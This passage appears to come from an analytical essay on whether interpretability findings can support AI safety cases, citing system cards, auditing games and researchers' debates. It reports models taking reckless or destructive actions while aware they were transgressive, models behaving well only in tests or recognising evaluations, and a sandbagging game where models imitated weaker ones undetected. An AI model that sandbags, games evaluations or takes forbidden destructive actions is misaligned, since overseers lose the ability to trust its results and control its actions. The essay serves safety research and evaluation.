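- **A random direction.** Pushing activations hard in almost any direction can change behaviour, so researchers should compare the result with an equally strong push in a random direction.
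- **A model with a known answer.** If nothing changes, the suppression may simply have failed. Running the same procedure on a model trained to behave well only in tests would reveal this.
- **A check for a second route.** The model may still recognise tests in some other way. Researchers can ask it, after the suppression, to tell test prompts from real ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, puts its analyses of the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". The analyses therefore serve as support for the behavioural evidence, and Anthropic's overall judgement seems to depend much more on the behaviour. The card also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and Anthropic attributes the change to incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity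 evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

In another case, Anthropic had already observed Claude Mythos 5 sometimes taking reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reported in the June system card that interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". The actions are evidence whatever is going on inside the model. The analyses add a claim about their cause, that the model isn't simply failing to notice that they are wrong.

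"Aware" may be a filler term here. A feature for wrongdoing might also be active when the model processes text about someone else's wrongdoing, or when it evaluates and rejects a forbidden action. Good controls would include equally drastic actions that the user had authorised, and forbidden actions that the model rejected. People can also test the claim by observing the model's behaviour, because a reminder in the prompt should help less if the model already recognises that the action is forbidden.

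A mistake about this claim could lead Anthropic to try the wrong remedy, but it wouldn't make the model look safer than it is. The claim therefore needs less scrutiny than one that reassures people.

Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, point out that the company's system cards use interpretability on questions with no known right answer. They add that the cards mostly hedge these findings because it's hard to know how far to trust them. Anthropic has reason to be cautious, given how poorly interpretability tools can do even when researchers know the answer.

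### Disagreements about what interpretability can carry

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that safety evaluations should test both what models do and how well their developers understand them. A deceptive model might behave well in every behavioural test, but a developer who understood it well would know that it was deceptive. Under the proposal, developers could choose how to reach that understanding.

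It is difficult to measure whether someone understands a safety case. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever decides on a release should show that they can explain the safety case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker should also keep a list of what they don't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. They have designed tests for the five abilities but haven't yet given them to anyone. For mechanistic explanations, prediction is the most useful of the five, because someone can explain a false account fluently and still predict the wrong results.

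Other researchers, including Nanda's team, judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both compare people or agents who have a tool with others who don't, so an impressive diagram counts only if it improves their answers. This approach is limited because researchers can score only tasks whose answers they know, and interpretability would be most valuable where they don't. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but argue that failure on tasks with known answers is a bad sign for the harder ones. That seems right, though success doesn't carry over as easily, since the same kinds of tools that found planted secrets didn't help with natural behaviours.

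Sceptics doubt that interpretability can support a safety argument. After working on causal scrubbing, Redwood's researchers had little hope of finding faithful explanations for large models. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools do not clearly help AI agents investigate models, and note that such agents can also work from behaviour alone. They cite Karvonen's work for the first claim, so a reviewer should count the two as one source. On this view, developers would do better to focus on behavioural tests, monitoring, and limiting what a model can do.

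Behavioural evidence can fail too. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained models to imitate a weaker model's answers, and the auditors couldn't detect them from transcripts or with prompts. If a model recognises every test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Developers can retrain or restrict the model without a mechanistic explanation. But to argue that it would behave well without those restrictions, they need evidence that a model imitating good behaviour couldn't produce, and the model's internals are an obvious place to look for it.

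These positions are easier to reconcile when we separate the uses they address. A sceptic who rejects explanations as premises can still accept them as leads. Hubinger's proposal sets a standard for developers to meet, whether or not current tools can meet it. The evidence up to late 2026 justifies using explanations as leads and, with good controls, as support, but not as premises about a large model. To use one as a premise, a developer would need to know how often the method gives false reassurance and false alarms on similar models. Taylor and colleagues did include clean models, which are needed to measure false alarms, but their final game had only three.
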